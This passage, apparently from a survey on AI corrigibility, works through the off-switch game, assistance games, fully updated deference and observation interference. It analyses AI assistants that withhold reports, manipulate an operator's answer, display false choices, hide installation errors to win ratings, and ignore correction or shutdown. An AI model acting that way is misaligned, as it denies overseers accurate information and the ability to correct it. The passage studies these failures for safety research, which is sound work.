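If the assistant has no messages, it can only ask "May I run this?" The user can't tell which script it has, so she says yes only on computer 4, where every script is safe. The expected payoff is 7.5. Grey scripts do little harm on any computer, but running them without asking would lower the expected payoff to 7.375, so the assistant always waits.

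If the AI can now send one of two messages, it does best to tell the human whether a script is red or blue, because the wrong one would do serious damage. She can then allow red scripts on computers 1 and 4, and blue scripts on computers 2 and 4. Together these scripts contribute 7.5 to the expected payoff, compared with 5 when she could allow them only on computer 4.

That leaves no message for grey scripts, so the assistant has two reasonable policies. It can use the "blue" message for grey scripts as well and always wait. The user then can't tell grey scripts from blue ones, so she blocks a grey script on computer 3, where it would have helped, and allows it on computer 2, where it does slight harm. The expected payoff is 9.75. Or the assistant can keep "blue" for blue scripts and run grey ones without asking. This gives the good result on computer 3 and small losses on computers 1 and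 2, for an expected payoff of 9.875. The second policy is better, so the assistant now waits only half the time.

With a third message, the assistant can name all three colours, so the user makes the right decision every time. The expected payoff is 10.375, and the assistant once again always waits.

The assistant gains nothing from avoiding shutdown for its own sake. Two messages let the pair treat red and blue scripts differently, which they couldn't do before, and the best way to use that ability is to stop asking about grey ones. Garber and colleagues show that one additional message can make an AI that always waits almost never wait. In the example, this would happen if nearly all the scripts were grey and the payoffs for red and blue were correspondingly larger.

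### What this means for a duty to inform

In these games, an AI with a duty to inform its overseer defers to her more if it can tell her everything relevant to her decision, but it may not if it can tell her only part of it. Partial reports are normal in practice, because an AI may know far more than will fit in a message, and the person reading it has limited time.

The designer could instead require the AI to wait every time. The table shows what that rule would cost in the two main examples.

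| Example | Messages | Best payoff | Payoff if it must always wait | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion | None | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| File deletion | Two | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three scripts | None | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Three scripts | Two | 9.875 | 9.75 | 0.125 |
| Three scripts | Three | 10.375 | 10.375 | 0 |

Under this rule, extra messages still never lower the payoff, since the players can ignore them. The designer can therefore require the AI to defer and still benefit from its reports. In the three-script example, the rule lowers the payoff very little, though the loss could be larger with other payoff values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* likewise makes deference part of the objective in this version of the game.

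The optimal policy by definition maximizes the shared payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that it may be worth accepting a lower payoff for more deference, because the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. If grey scripts have a drawback that the function leaves out, an assistant that waits gives the human a chance to object. They leave open how often cases like their examples arise in practice, and they assume a single round, free feedback and a rational human.

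In the off-switch game, an assistant's incentive to inform the user follows from the game itself, but it covers only messages that could change whether she lets the assistant act. If the assistant is waiting to run a script and notices that a backup of unrelated files has failed, it has no reason to tell her, because her only choices in the game are to allow the script or stop it.

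## Asking questions in assistance games

In the off-switch game, the only question the AI can ask is "May I?". The game is a small case of the assistance game, a broader model in which an AI can ask about anything its designers let it express. A human and an AI act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the human knows what that function rewards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed this model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the problem of aligning an AI with human values. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from her behaviour and assumes she acts as if she were alone. In the cooperative version, she knows the AI is learning from her and has a reason to act informatively, because a better informed AI is more useful to her.

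*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, a follow-up from 2017, sets out the parts of the game:

- S, the possible states of the world, and T, the probability of each next state given the current one and what both players do
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the AI (the "robot")
- Θ, the possible goals, one of which, θ, is the human's actual goal
- r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive
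- P₀, the starting probabilities of states and goals
- γ, a discount that makes later rewards count for less

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises their expected total reward:

J = E[ Σ γᵗ × r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

If asking is one of the AI's actions and answering is one of the human's, the AI will ask whenever the answer raises J by more than the interruption lowers it, even though this definition doesn't mention questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the best solutions include active learning by the AI and active teaching by the human. They also prove that a human who acts as if she were alone does worse than one who takes the AI's ignorance into account.

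### The folder as an assistance game

In the folder example, Θ has two members, one in which the user wants the archive deleted and one in which she wants it kept. The assistant can delete, leave or ask, and she can answer yes or no. If the assistant acts on her answer, she does best by telling the truth, because they share one payoff, which a false "yes" would change from 0 to −20 and a false "no" from 10 to 0. The original calculation assumed she was honest, but here her honesty follows from the shared payoff. The three options are worth the same as in that calculation, so the best policy is still to ask when p, the assistant's probability that she wants the archive deleted, is between 0.1 and 0.95.

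In this game, "yes" could mean either "delete it" or "keep it", and the user and the assistant would do equally well as long as they both used the same meaning. If they used different meanings, the assistant would delete exactly the archives she wanted to keep, and at p = 0.6 asking would be worth −9. Plain answers in English avoid this mismatch, but to interpret hints, gestures and half-finished work, the assistant needs an accurate model of how the user communicates.

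### Asking when the question comes up

A simpler design, traditional reward learning, would learn the reward function first and act on it afterwards. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shah and colleagues (2020) showed that an assistant in an assistance game can satisfy people's preferences better than this design. One advantage is that it can ask only the questions that turn out to matter.

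Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the folder contains damaged files. If it does, knowing where the user wants them put is worth 6, and a question still subtracts 1. An assistant that has to finish learning before it opens the folder expects the answer to be worth 0.6, which is less than the 1 a question subtracts, so it doesn't ask and has to guess if damaged files appear. An assistant that learns while it works opens the folder first and asks only if it finds damaged files, which is worth 0.1 × (6 − 1), or 0.5, on average.

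If the answer were worth 20, the first system would also ask, for an expected gain of 1, but it would interrupt every user to help one in ten. The assistant would ask only that one, for an expected gain of 1.9. Merging learning with acting thus makes questions rarer and better timed, and the user does not need to predict which of her preferences will be relevant.

### Assistants trained in simulation

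Finding the best policy is much harder in larger games. For a given human policy, the AI faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which it can't see part of the situation and has to track probabilities for that part. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human knows everything in the game to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. In the paper's larger games, the human took actions that taught the robot, and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

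Woodward and colleagues (2020) trained agents on small assistance games, and the agents learned to answer questions without being programmed to. This is direct evidence that training on a shared reward can produce the behaviour. But the simulated partners in such work come from reinforcement learning or planning, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) warn in *AssistanceZero* that such partners can behave very differently from real people.

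Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. The assistant has to help the human build a house from a plan that only the human can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The pair gains one point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses one for each incorrect one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly because most of the assistant's changes early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, estimates how well the game is going, and suggests moves. The search then uses these outputs to choose an action.

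The researchers needed a simulated human to train the assistant. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and combined the model with planning so that the simulated human built at about the speed of a real person. They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training was based on that of language models. One had learned to predict human actions, and the other had been trained further on recordings of an expert helper.

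| Assistant | House completed | Human block changes | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Further trained on an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice, then alone and with three different helpers in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the assistant trained on expert recordings 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone.

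AssistanceZero can't ask questions because its only actions are to move, place a block, break a block or wait. It learns by watching the player and from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Guessing first and accepting correction later works well with blocks, which are easy to remove, but would be a bad approach where mistakes are hard to undo, such as deleting files from an archive. The experiment shows that assistance games can scale to complicated goals, but it doesn't test whether clarifying questions would appear at that scale. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to appear if the same method is applied to chat, where messages would count as actions, but leave that to future work.

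### Learning to understand each other

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how a human and an assistant could learn to cooperate without a common language. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward. Her action has to both earn reward directly and show the assistant what she wants.

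The number of possible policy pairs grows exponentially. With only ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for both players and prove that, over many rounds, the pair's total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, which most computer scientists think are different, are the same.

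The total shortfall from that 63 per cent benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average shortfall per round takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree at the start on a code that links sequences of her actions to assistant policies, the total grows only as √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

These guarantees depend on demanding conditions. The human, like the assistant, has to follow a prescribed algorithm. Hers is harder because she must work out good policies for both players and change them rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Her preferences can vary from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant has done. The assistant must also see the reward after every round. A real assistant may not see any such score after deleting the wrong archive, and its user is unlikely to be following an algorithm. The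 result concerns whether two cooperative learners can build up a code efficiently, and gives little indication of how many questions an assistant would ask someone who already shares a language with it.

### Watching instead of asking

Asking is only one way to learn the reward, and the optimal policy uses whichever way loses the least reward. Suppose that p = 0.6 and the assistant can watch the user work for an hour without losing any reward. She has a 95 per cent chance of opening the archive in that hour if she wants to keep it, and no chance if she wants it deleted.

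If she opens the archive, the assistant leaves it alone. If she doesn't, p rises to 0.6/0.62, or about 0.97, which is above the threshold for deleting without asking. Watching is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.02 × 20, or 5.6, while asking straight away is worth 5. The assistant therefore never asks, and in 2 per cent of cases it deletes an archive she wanted.

Not asking is the right decision here, given the payoffs. But the user never learns that the assistant was unsure, so nothing prompts her to mention what it got wrong. A designer who wants the assistant to ask questions so that users will correct such mistakes has to value asking separately from the payoffs, which makes it a required behaviour.

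Watching a person can also mislead an assistant when she is still finding out what she likes. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* describes an assistance game in which the human chooses among several actions with unknown rewards and learns about them as she goes. Her early choices may be experiments, and an assistant that treats them as settled preferences will learn the wrong goal. Asking her only partly solves this, because she may not know the answer yet.

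### Fully updated deference

As the assistant learns, its reason to ask weakens. If e is all the evidence it has gathered, the value of another answer is

E[ max over a of E(r | a, e, answer) ] − max over a of E(r | a, e)

This is zero when no possible answer would change what the assistant does. It may have become certain of the user's goal, or it may still be uncertain in a way that she can't help with. Either way, it now maximises a fixed quantity, the average reward of each action over the goals it still thinks possible:

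Σ P(θ | e) × r(a; θ)

An uncertain AI has a reason to defer to its overseer because she can give it information. Once she has no more information to give, that reason disappears, and the AI has the usual incentive to resist being stopped or changed. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

For example, suppose the assistant puts p at 0.999 and believes that the user misspeaks one time in ten. She tells it to keep the archive. The assistant treats her order as evidence and, by Bayes' rule, lowers p only to about 0.991. This change is too small to alter its decision, so it deletes the archive without asking whether she meant the order.

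If the AI is right about the human's goal, this does her little harm. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI playing an assistance game shuts down whenever the human's information makes that the better choice. The proof assumes that the AI knows her values, knows everything she has observed and can reliably shut itself down, and that she never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. But they also show that this behaviour does not guarantee that the AI would still obey her if being obeyed were what she wanted most. If the AI is wrong about her goal, she has lost her means of correcting it when she needs it.

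### An AI that is uncertain about the wrong thing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the AI's reward function may be wrong from the start. An AI chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, whose value depends on an aspect of the human's preferences that the AI doesn't know. The human recommends an action, but the AI decides. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed one sign in the AI's reward function.

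| Action | Actual value if θ = 0 | Actual value if θ = 1 | Faulty AI's value if θ = 0 | Faulty AI's value if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 2 | −50 | 2 | 54 |

The AI knows that the two values of θ are equally likely. A correctly built AI would choose the safe action if it knew nothing more, but would take the risky one if it learned that θ was 0. Learning θ would raise its expected payoff by 0.5, so it has a reason to ask. The faulty AI is just as uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action in either case. No answer could change its choice, so it has no reason to ask and ignores whatever the human recommends. The human loses 50 in the 5 per cent of cases where the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which makes her expected payoff negative whatever she does.

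A shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to use it. If the designers program the AI to obey a shutdown order directly, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the AI down if it starts on the risky one. Her expected payoff is then 0.9. But if the faulty AI can reach its goal without passing the point where she could stop it, it does so.

*Human Control* and other later work cite this example as evidence that a wrong prior (the probabilities the AI starts with) can make such an AI ignore instructions. The worked cases all use a wrong reward function, but Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problems "with trivial modification". In the folder example, an assistant that starts with p at exactly 1 will stay there, because "keep it" starts with a probability of zero and Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the evidence. *AI Research Considerations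 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) draws the general lesson that the AI's uncertainty about its reward has to be specified appropriately.

Carey also finds a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed for robots whose models are missing features. In this test, the robot obeys for a while and checks whether its model explains the orders. Suppose the human keeps choosing the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats the two as one action, which the robot always carries out in the worse way. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test and then does the wrong thing permanently. It also couldn't ask her which of the two she meant, because it doesn't distinguish them.

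### An answer that the AI has distorted

In the examples so far, the AI has either wanted an honest answer or had no use for one. In an example by Carey and Everitt, it asks for an answer but prefers a distorted one. An operator has one of three preferences, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the AI has to choose the matching action. The AI can manipulate her before she reports her preference. If it doesn't, her report is accurate. If it does, she reports the next number up, or 0 if her preference is 2.

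An AI that knows this can infer that she meant 0 when it hears 1, so it loses no information by manipulating her. In this game, manipulating her and correctly decoding her answer has a higher expected utility than the 2/3 it gets from asking honestly and doing as she says. The AI therefore manipulates her, then does what she wanted instead of what she said.

The danger comes from a second operator, whom manipulation affects differently. In their text, Carey and Everitt describe her as reporting accurately even when manipulated, but they also write that the AI's best response is to add one to her report. If her report were accurate, adding one would always give the wrong answer. The response does fit the caption to their diagram, where manipulation changes her report in a different way. If it moves her report up by two, adding one brings it back to her real preference. On either reading, an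 AI that decodes one operator's answers by the rule for the other gets every answer wrong. Its expected utility is then −2/3, which is worse than shutting down.

Carey and Everitt say that the AI will manipulate the operator if it thinks one model of her is more likely than the other. Their reported values suggest that it usually needs to be much surer than that. Suppose that manipulating her and correctly decoding her answer is worth 0.1 more than asking honestly. If the AI thinks the two models equally likely, manipulation has an expected utility of 0.05, compared with 0.67 for asking honestly. The AI gains by manipulating her only if it is more than about 93 per cent sure which model is right. Doubt about how she would respond to manipulation therefore protects her, as long as the AI trusts her unmanipulated answer.

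### Would a broader prior keep the AI asking?

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on assistance games, and his colleagues reply to these objections that a broad enough prior keeps the AI uncertain. If the AI never rules out the human's actual goal, it can still learn that goal from evidence, and little is lost if it stops asking only after it has learned what she wants.

A recent result supports part of this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot building one of two shapes, with one block left for each to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. She wants the first. A robot that assumes she acts as if alone reasons that someone building the first shape would certainly use the side, while someone building the second might start with either. If it starts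 with probability b for the first shape and sees her use the side, its new probability is

2b / (1 + b)

When b is 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she uses the top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and completes the same wrong shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, she can't correct the robot in that step.

A robot that treats her move as a deliberate signal does better. It infers that if she had wanted the second shape, she would have used the top, because that was less likely to mislead a robot that took her literally. The side must therefore mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for a fully rational human this works for any b above zero, in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. So a small probability can be enough for the AI to accept a correction.

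Giving an alternative some probability may not be enough to make the AI ask about it. In the folder example, if the assistant gives "keep it" a probability of 3 per cent, the expected harm of deleting is 0.03 × 20, or 0.6, which is less than the penalty for asking. Suppose its prior also covers the possibility that the law requires her to keep the folder, so that deleting it would do 500 units of harm. If that possibility accounts for 1 of the 3 percentage points, the expected harm is 0.02 × 20 + 0.01 × 500, or 5.4, which is more than the penalty, so the assistant asks. The prior therefore has to include disasters as well as ordinary alternatives, and give them enough probability to make asking worthwhile.

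Carey objects that an AI can't reason about every possible world and every possible value function, because the computation is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, which can leave out a possibility that matters. A broad prior over goals also doesn't fix a sign error elsewhere in the code or an error in the model that mixes up two actions. For these cases, Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

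The prior has to be broad about what the user wants but fairly narrow about what her answers mean. If the assistant thought her "yes" was equally likely to mean "delete it" or "keep it", it would learn nothing from her answer, and asking would only subtract 1, so it wouldn't ask. Russell's reply is therefore strongest for plain questions in a shared language about alternatives the designers thought to include, and weakest for mistakes nobody foresaw, which are the ones a corrigible AI most needs its overseer to catch.

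## Reporting and withholding information in assistance games

In the assistance games of the previous section, the AI could ask the human about her goal but had little to tell her, because she already saw the state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each player sees only part of that state. After every move, each player receives an observation that depends on the new state and on what both players just did, so the AI's actions can change what the human sees as well as what happens. The rest of the game is unchanged.

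An AI's action counts as observation interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have told the human more. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state of the world. For example, a bank statement is more informative than its closing balance, because you can copy the balance from the statement but can't rebuild the statement from the balance. An assistant that deletes a log because it needs the disk space isn't interfering, because keeping the log wouldn't have freed the space and so would have had a different effect.

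Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because interference need not give the human false beliefs. If she knows the assistant wipes the log every Friday, an empty log on a Friday leaves her uncertain but doesn't mislead her. They prove that a human who knows the AI's policy, or has well-calibrated beliefs about it, can always work out accurate probabilities for the state of the world. Their model therefore already includes much of what transparency is supposed to provide, since an overseer who knows the AI's policy knows what it will do in each situation.

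### Turning the log back on

In their simplest example, an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Not running the experiment is worth 0.

If the assistant leaves logging off, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it and the pair gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she sees whether the installation worked and runs the experiment only when it did, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its own failures, although the reward has no term for honesty.

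Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes. The human can ignore any detail she doesn't need, just as a single agent can ignore information it has no use for.

### Hiding versions that won't work

The argument fails when the AI knows something the human doesn't. In the next example, a user lists the versions of a package that she can install. There are ten versions, but only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The list shows her which versions are available, but only the AI knows which are compatible. The AI can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. She gets a payoff of 1 if she installs a version that works and 0 otherwise.

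Suppose the full list shows six versions and three of them are compatible. If the assistant leaves the list alone, the human has to guess and succeeds half the time. If it removes the incompatible versions, she always succeeds. She can take the shorter list at face value, without decoding anything. Every optimal pair of policies in this game includes interference.

To reconcile this with the value of information, Emmons and colleagues give a second definition, which judges the AI's whole policy instead of each action. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns which versions work, while someone who sees only that versions are missing loses information. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this second sense. The second definition also counts some failures to act as interference. For example,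 if the assistant knows that a door is locked, not trying the handle is interference, because trying it would show the human that the door is locked without changing anything.

The assistant needs to edit the list only because it can't send messages. If it can report everything it has observed without penalty, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference under either definition. It can show the whole list and say which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and the human may misunderstand them. The theorem doesn't cover channels too small to carry everything the assistant knows, and in the off-switch game such channels could make an AI defer less.

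### Showing a false choice to learn a preference

The cluster example reverses the roles in the version list example, where the AI knew something it couldn't tell the human. A user picks one of two computers, or nodes, for a job. She cares a lot whether a node is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little whether a CPU comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant, which knows neither preference, watches her choose and later has to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her.

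Sometimes both nodes on offer are CPU nodes. If the assistant shows her this, she picks her favourite make, and the assistant learns nothing about her preference regarding GPUs. If it instead makes one node look like a GPU node, her choice reveals that preference. A correct first choice is worth 1 and a correct later choice is worth 10. If the assistant initially considers each preference equally likely, the average payoffs are as follows.

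| Display | Her choice now | Assistant's choice later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One node shown falsely as a GPU node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The assistant does 4.5 better if it shows her a choice that doesn't exist. This is interference under both definitions, and it goes further than removing options from a list because what she sees is false.

She could make the trick unnecessary by using her choice as a code, for example by picking the left-hand node if she prefers GPUs. But she would have to agree on the code with the assistant in advance and sometimes take the node she likes less, which Emmons and colleagues find implausible. They prove that for some games, every optimal pair of policies requires either the human to choose against her immediate interest in this way or the AI to interfere. Messages from the AI don't help, because she has the information the AI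 lacks. If both can communicate freely, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never interferes, and she picks what she likes and believes what she sees.

The obvious alternative is to ask her. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking is reasonable for one decision but burdensome when an assistant has many to make. That is a weak defence of this example, because her taste in processors doesn't change, so one answer would serve for all later decisions.

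### A manual or a summary

Free messages remove both motives, but a third remains if the human makes mistakes. For example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

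Emmons and colleagues use the off-switch game's model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but turn its parameter β round, so that a larger β means a more reliable human. With β at 1, her results are:

| What she reads | Value of the better setting, as she sees it | How often she picks the worse one | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
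| Manual | 1 or 7 | 26.9% or 0.1% | 3.86 |

The manual makes her slightly more careful when the choice matters a lot and much more careless when it matters a little. The added carelessness does more harm than the added care does good, so the best assistant gives her the summary. Neither player has private information in this game, so a message would add nothing. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every value of β there is some game in which the best assistant interferes for this reason.

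The paper describes the manual as longer and easier to misread, but the calculation contains no penalty for length. The summary's advantage comes entirely from people choosing more carelessly when less is at stake, and it depends on how careless they are. At a β of 0.5, the same user would average 3.71 with the manual and 3.52 with the summary, and the two are about equal when β is 0.77. The example shows that human error can be a reason to withhold detail, but it is weak support for giving people summaries in general.

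### How many products to hide

Emmons and colleagues then simulated a game in which hiding products has both a benefit and a drawback. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The user sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some or all of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the user chooses from the rest by the first quality. The assistant does best to hide the products with the lowest second quality, counting any it hasn't seen as 0.5.

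They ran 30,000 trials for each setting, varying the user's reliability from a β of 0.01 to 100 and the number of products the assistant had information about from none to all five. The rules of the game give exact averages for the extreme cases, a user who picks at random and one who never errs:

| Products hidden | Random user, assistant knows 2 | Error-free user, assistant knows 0 | Error-free user, assistant knows 2 | Error-free user, assistant knows 5 |
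|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

These results match the trends in the simulation. With a user who chooses at random, the assistant should hide four of the five products, in effect deciding for her. With an error-free user, the assistant should hide none if it knows nothing, one if it has information about two products, and two or three if it knows about all five. Hiding more would make too little use of what she knows. If the assistant could tell an error-free user all five of its figures, she would average 1.48, which is more than she can average when it hides products instead.

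### Ratings that reward a hidden error

An assistant trained on human ratings may do the opposite of the assistant that turned the log back on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with a rater who sees only part of what the AI does. She rates each run by the return she expects given what she saw, and the training algorithm treats her ratings as if she had seen everything. With enough ratings, the algorithm favours whatever policy looks best to her. This analysis formalises Christiano's informed oversight problem in a way that allows proofs.

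In the paper's main example, an AI installs graphics drivers and then tries to install a second package. It can run the second installation normally or with an option that suppresses error messages. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater doesn't know whether the AI stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure, and considers a hidden failure 5 units worse than one shown in the log.

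| What happened | Actual return | What the log shows | Return she estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the drivers | 1 | Drivers installed | −1 |
| Second package failed, error logged | −4 | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 |
| Second package failed, error hidden | −9 | Drivers installed | −1 |
| Second package installed | 11 | Both installed | 11 |

Hiding a failure raises its apparent return by 3 and lowers its actual return by 5, so training produces an AI that hides its failures. In general, if r is the extra harm of a hidden failure, the AI learns to hide errors whenever the rater's suspicion is below

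5 / (5 + r)

When r is 5, that threshold is one half. When r is 0, the AI hides its errors unless she is certain that a log without error messages means a hidden failure.

A rater can be too suspicious. Suppose the second installation is so unlikely to work that the AI should stop after installing the drivers. A very suspicious rater treats the short log as a probable cover-up and marks it down, so the AI learns to attempt the installation and leave the errors visible to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving up real value to correct the rater's underestimate of the AI's work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The opposite fault is deceptive inflation, which means looking better by making the rater overestimate the work. Training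 favours the policy that looks best to the rater. Their theorem covers cases in which the state fully determines what the rater sees. If the favoured policy isn't really the best, and the best policy doesn't look equally good, then the favoured policy must show at least one of these faults.

The games of Emmons and colleagues differ from this in two ways. First, their user needs the error message to decide whether to run the experiment, whereas the rater only compares finished runs and makes no decision that the message would improve. Second, their user knows the assistant's policy. Lang and colleagues show that if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average and the AI would gain nothing by hiding errors, but they call that case unrealistic.

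As a partial remedy, they gave the training algorithm a correct model of what the rater sees and believes. In four test settings where ordinary training failed, this produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the AI still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so the algorithm can't infer from the ratings how much the rater dislikes the suppression.

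### The backup again

If we model the folder example as an assistance game, the assistant's reward is the user's reward, so her gain from repairing the failed backup counts toward it even if the designers never thought of backups. The requirement to inform her therefore follows from the assistance game, though it did not follow from utility indifference or the off-switch game. The table uses the earlier figures of a gain of 4 from a repair and a loss of 0.5 for the message.

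| Situation | Value of telling her |
|---|---|
| Backup failed, she can repair it | 3.5 |
| Backup failed, 10% chance that she can repair it | −0.1 |
| Backup failed, nothing can be done | −0.5 |
| Assistant broke the backup, she can repair it | 3.5 |
| Assistant broke the backup, nothing can be done | −0.5 |

The assistant reports its own damage as it reports anyone else's, because it has no rating to protect. This is an advantage over the assistant she rated at the end of the day, which gained 6.5 marks by saying nothing. But the unrated assistant reports only what can improve a decision. Christiano attached no such condition to his wish to "remain informed". Someone whose assistant has destroyed her backup would want to know, even if the files could not be recovered.

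She would want to know partly because the accident is evidence about the assistant, and she might watch the assistant more closely or stop using it. In the game, that evidence has no value to her, because both players know that the assistant shares her reward and she cannot decide whether to keep using it. Designers could add that decision. They could also include her knowledge in the description of the world and give her a preference for being told. The assistant would then report the loss if being told added more than 0.5 to her reward. Designers would have to anticipate the need for either change.

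The second definition of interference comes closer to a duty to inform. If reporting didn't reduce the reward, silence about the backup would count as interference, since a report would tell her more and leave the world and the reward unchanged. Some optimal policy would then include the report. But a policy of silence would be just as good whenever she couldn't act on the news, so the theorem allows the report but doesn't require it. When reporting subtracts 0.5 from the reward, reporting and silence no longer have the same reward, so silence isn't interference.

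### A warning that would change nothing

News can be useful and still go unreported if the AI expects the human to ignore it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that has detected a broken shelf bracket. Grabbing an item from the top shelf at speed is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent, so she expects

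0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and would let the robot go ahead. The robot can only ask for oversight, which subtracts 100, and she settles whether she would step in before she learns whether it has asked. Asking would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and it grabs the item from a shelf that it knows will collapse.

If the operator and the robot had agreed that a request means a hazard, she would step in and their expected payoff would rise by 96. Tong also considers repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn from what happens or from the robot's earlier requests. Learning from what happens could be harmful, since in this example a stack may have to topple before she is convinced. Learning from requests is safer, but she responds one round late.

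The robot's silence follows from the shared payoff. An assistant whose user never reads its messages would not mention the backup for the same reason. Most people would still blame a colleague who said nothing about the bracket because he assumed nobody would listen.

### Does a well-meant omission break the requirement?

Arguably, a corrigible AI doesn't have to report everything. An employer who has an assistant sort her post doesn't want to see every circular. By Christiano's own argument, an AI should serve the overseer's preferences about what she hears, and many people would rather have a list of the versions that work than a list of all ten. If she knows how the assistant filters the list, it hasn't deceived her. Emmons and colleagues stress that all the interference in their results is for the human's benefit, and conclude that not all interference is bad. *Fundamental Impossibility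 Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives another reason for selective disclosure, which a game with only one human leaves out. It proves that when an attacker also hears what an AI tells a defender, telling part of the truth can help the defender in cases where telling all of it can't.

The other answer is that it does, because the AI decides what counts as well meant. Suppose the assistant's compatibility data is out of date, so it removes a version that would have worked. A user could spot the mistake from the full list and the assistant's comments, but would see nothing wrong with the short list. Christiano also wanted to find out whether he had built the right AI, and an omission that is harmless from an AI with the right goal can hide evidence that another AI's goal is wrong. Emmons and colleagues themselves expect real assistants to interfere for a mix of good and bad reasons, and the user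 may not be able to tell which.

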